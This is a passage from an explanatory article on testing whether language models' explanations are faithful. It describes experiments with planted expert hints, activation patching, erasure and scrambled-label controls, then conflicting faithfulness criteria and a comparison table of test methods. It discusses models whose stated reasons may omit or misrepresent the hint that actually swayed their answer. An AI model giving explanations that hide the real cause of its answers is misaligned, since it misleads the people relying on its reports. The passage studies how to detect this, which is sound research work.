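The models chose the same wrong options about 22% of the time without the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked the model in a separate turn why it had chosen its option and had it continue from the word "Because". The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, which may have slightly lowered the rates at which they mentioned the expert. A hand check found eight mentions that the automatic search had missed, and in seven of them the text stopped just before the word that would have identified the expert.

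An explanation can leave out a cause without giving a false one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that tests with planted hints wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that such a test had flagged were faithful according to other measures. But another measure can settle whether they are faithful only if it has passed a check against known causes, and most measures in the table above did poorly on such checks.

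Eftekharizadeh asks more narrowly whether the model draws on the expert's opinion at all while it writes the explanation. The model may have worked back from the chosen option and made up a plausible reason, or the opinion may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. The text would look the same either way, so the study examines the model's internal activity.

### Why finding, locating and moving are not enough

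As evidence that a model used a piece of information, researchers commonly find the information in the model's activity, locate the components that seem to carry it, or change the output by copying activity from one run to another. Eftekharizadeh found that each kind of evidence can appear even when the model didn't use the information.

The expert's chosen option was easy to find in the models' activity, where it accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation between prompts in which the expert named different options. This is unsurprising, because the option is written in the prompt. In two of the models it was easiest to read in the second or third layer, where the network has hardly processed the words.

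Results from a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, show that how easily the expert's choice can be read from a model is a poor guide to how much the expert influences its answers. The expert changed Llama-3.2-1B's answers less than half as often as Llama-3.2-3B's (29.7 points against 63.8), yet its choice was almost equally easy to read in both.

Some components matter for almost any output, which makes it harder to locate those responsible for a particular effect. In a preliminary experiment with a different kind of cue, 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random sets of similar components. For the explanation, the ratio was 1.85, and the effect was small compared with its variation between questions. Both of these explanation measures fell below the required value of 2.0. Under a different scoring method, the ratio for the answer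 fell to 1.28, and one randomly chosen component reproduced the whole effect.

To test movement, Eftekharizadeh copied activity from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained. This shifted the probabilities for the start of the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activity from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. Copying in activity therefore had an effect, but the expert's opinion in the source run made little difference. With a better-matched comparison prompt, that difference was indistinguishable from zero.

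An earlier version of this experiment compared prompts with and without the expert's sentence. Removing the sentence moved every later word to a new position, and that shift produced what looked like a successful result.

### The scrambled-label control

The most promising result came from erasing the information. The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's activity when the expert names one wrong option, and again when the expert names another.
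2. From many such pairs, estimate the direction in which activity moves when the expert switches between the two options.
3. On a new question, remove the part of the activity that lies along this direction, at the last word before the answer.
4. Measure how far the probabilities for the start of the explanation move towards those the model would have given if the expert had named the other option.

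In Llama-3.2-3B, the erasure produced 0.28% of the movement that a real change of opinion would have caused. This tiny effect was statistically clear and larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with similar statistical properties. Without another control, it would have looked like evidence that the explanation depends on the expert's opinion.

Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure after randomly renaming the options for each question used in step 2, so that the estimated direction no longer corresponded to any particular switch. Erasing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the original result could have come from the procedure itself. A rule fixed in advance required this share to be below 50%, even allowing for the margin of error.

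The control may be somewhat too strict. The scrambled direction comes from the same differences in activity as the real one, so it may still point towards a mixture of the options, and erasing it could also remove some of the expert's opinion. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares, and describes the control as a stress test. Still, a result that shrinks this much under scrambling can't support a claim about one particular piece of information.

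Erasure had no detectable effect in either Qwen model. When Eftekharizadeh replaced the activity along the direction with its value under the other opinion, Qwen3-1.7B again showed none, and Qwen3-8B showed about 0.01% of the natural change.

Only Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion, and only for replacement. The effect was about 0.05% of the natural change and exceeded both controls in all three repetitions. But the replacements along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random one, so the size of the edits may explain the difference. Erasure also looked promising in this model on the questions used to set up the experiment, but the effect disappeared on the final test questions.

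Every result in the study is also ambiguous because the answer being explained stayed the same when the expert's opinion changed. The expert therefore agreed with the answer in one prompt and disagreed with it in the other. An effect could come from this change in agreement rather than from the option the expert named.

### "Not established" is not "absent"

Each failed test covers one kind of edit, at one place and one strength, so Eftekharizadeh doesn't conclude that the explanations ignore the expert. The expert's opinion could reach the explanation through other components, or in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. A failure means only that the test didn't establish use of the information through the tested route.

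To count as a success, an intervention's effect must be statistically clear and also larger than the effect of a control edit of similar size. The control should resemble the real intervention in every relevant way but lack the specific information. By this standard, the patching results of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane are better supported, because their random-position control rarely produced the predicted answer. But they tested reasoning written before the answer. It is harder to tell whether a model's explanation of an answer it has already given draws on the real cause, because the explanation can be fluent either way.

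### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Tests can disagree even when the true cause is known, because "faithful" can mean different things. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare formal criteria for explanations that mark or score the important parts of an input. Sufficiency tests whether the marked words alone would support the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction weakens when those words are deleted. Infidelity tests whether importance scores correctly predict how the output changes when the input changes. They prove that any two of these three criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

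For example, a model might give the review "Great film, not boring" a 95% probability of being positive. One explanation might mark "great" and another might mark "not".

| Marked word | Probability with only this word | Loss (sufficiency) | Probability without this word | Loss (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 90% | 5 points | 70% | 25 points |
| not | 40% | 55 points | 40% | 55 points |

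"Great" scores better on sufficiency, where a small loss is better, and "not" scores better on comprehensiveness, where a large loss is better. Both results are correct, because sufficiency measures what is enough for the prediction and comprehensiveness measures what the prediction depends on.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people have to decide what an explanation means before they can test it, and that its purpose can help them decide. Their case study is the notice in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Their analysis doesn't cover explanations in ordinary sentences, but these are at least as open to interpretation. "Refused because of the debt ratio" could mean that the ratio was enough for a refusal, or that a lower ratio would have led to approval.

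### The four kinds of test compared

In the table, a positive result means that a consistency test found more contradictions than expected by chance, that predictions improved in a simulatability test, or that one of the two interventions changed the output as predicted. Yeo and colleagues favour activation patching partly because edited text can be unlike anything the model normally processes. The scrambled-label results show that patching and related edits to internal activity also need careful controls.

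| Test | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows | Main source of error | Use on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency test | The model's replies | A false report, an unstable process, or both | Stable reasons, the same false reason every time, or questions too easy to expose a problem | Ambiguous questions and misjudged contradictions | Yes |
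| Simulatability | The model's replies and someone to predict them | The explanation helps to predict related answers, whatever produced them | The explanation adds little to what the case already reveals, or the predictor misread it | Choice of predictor and of related cases | Yes |
| Text editing | The ability to change written reasoning and let the model continue | The answer depends on the edited text in that context | The model didn't use the step, or it recovered the information elsewhere | Edits that are too weak or too unnatural | Only where the provider allows users to edit the reasoning |
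| Activation patching | The model's internal activity | Activity at that place affects the output, if the effect exceeds that of matched controls | An effect is not established for that place and method | General disruption mistaken for a specific effect | Only by the developer or with its permission |
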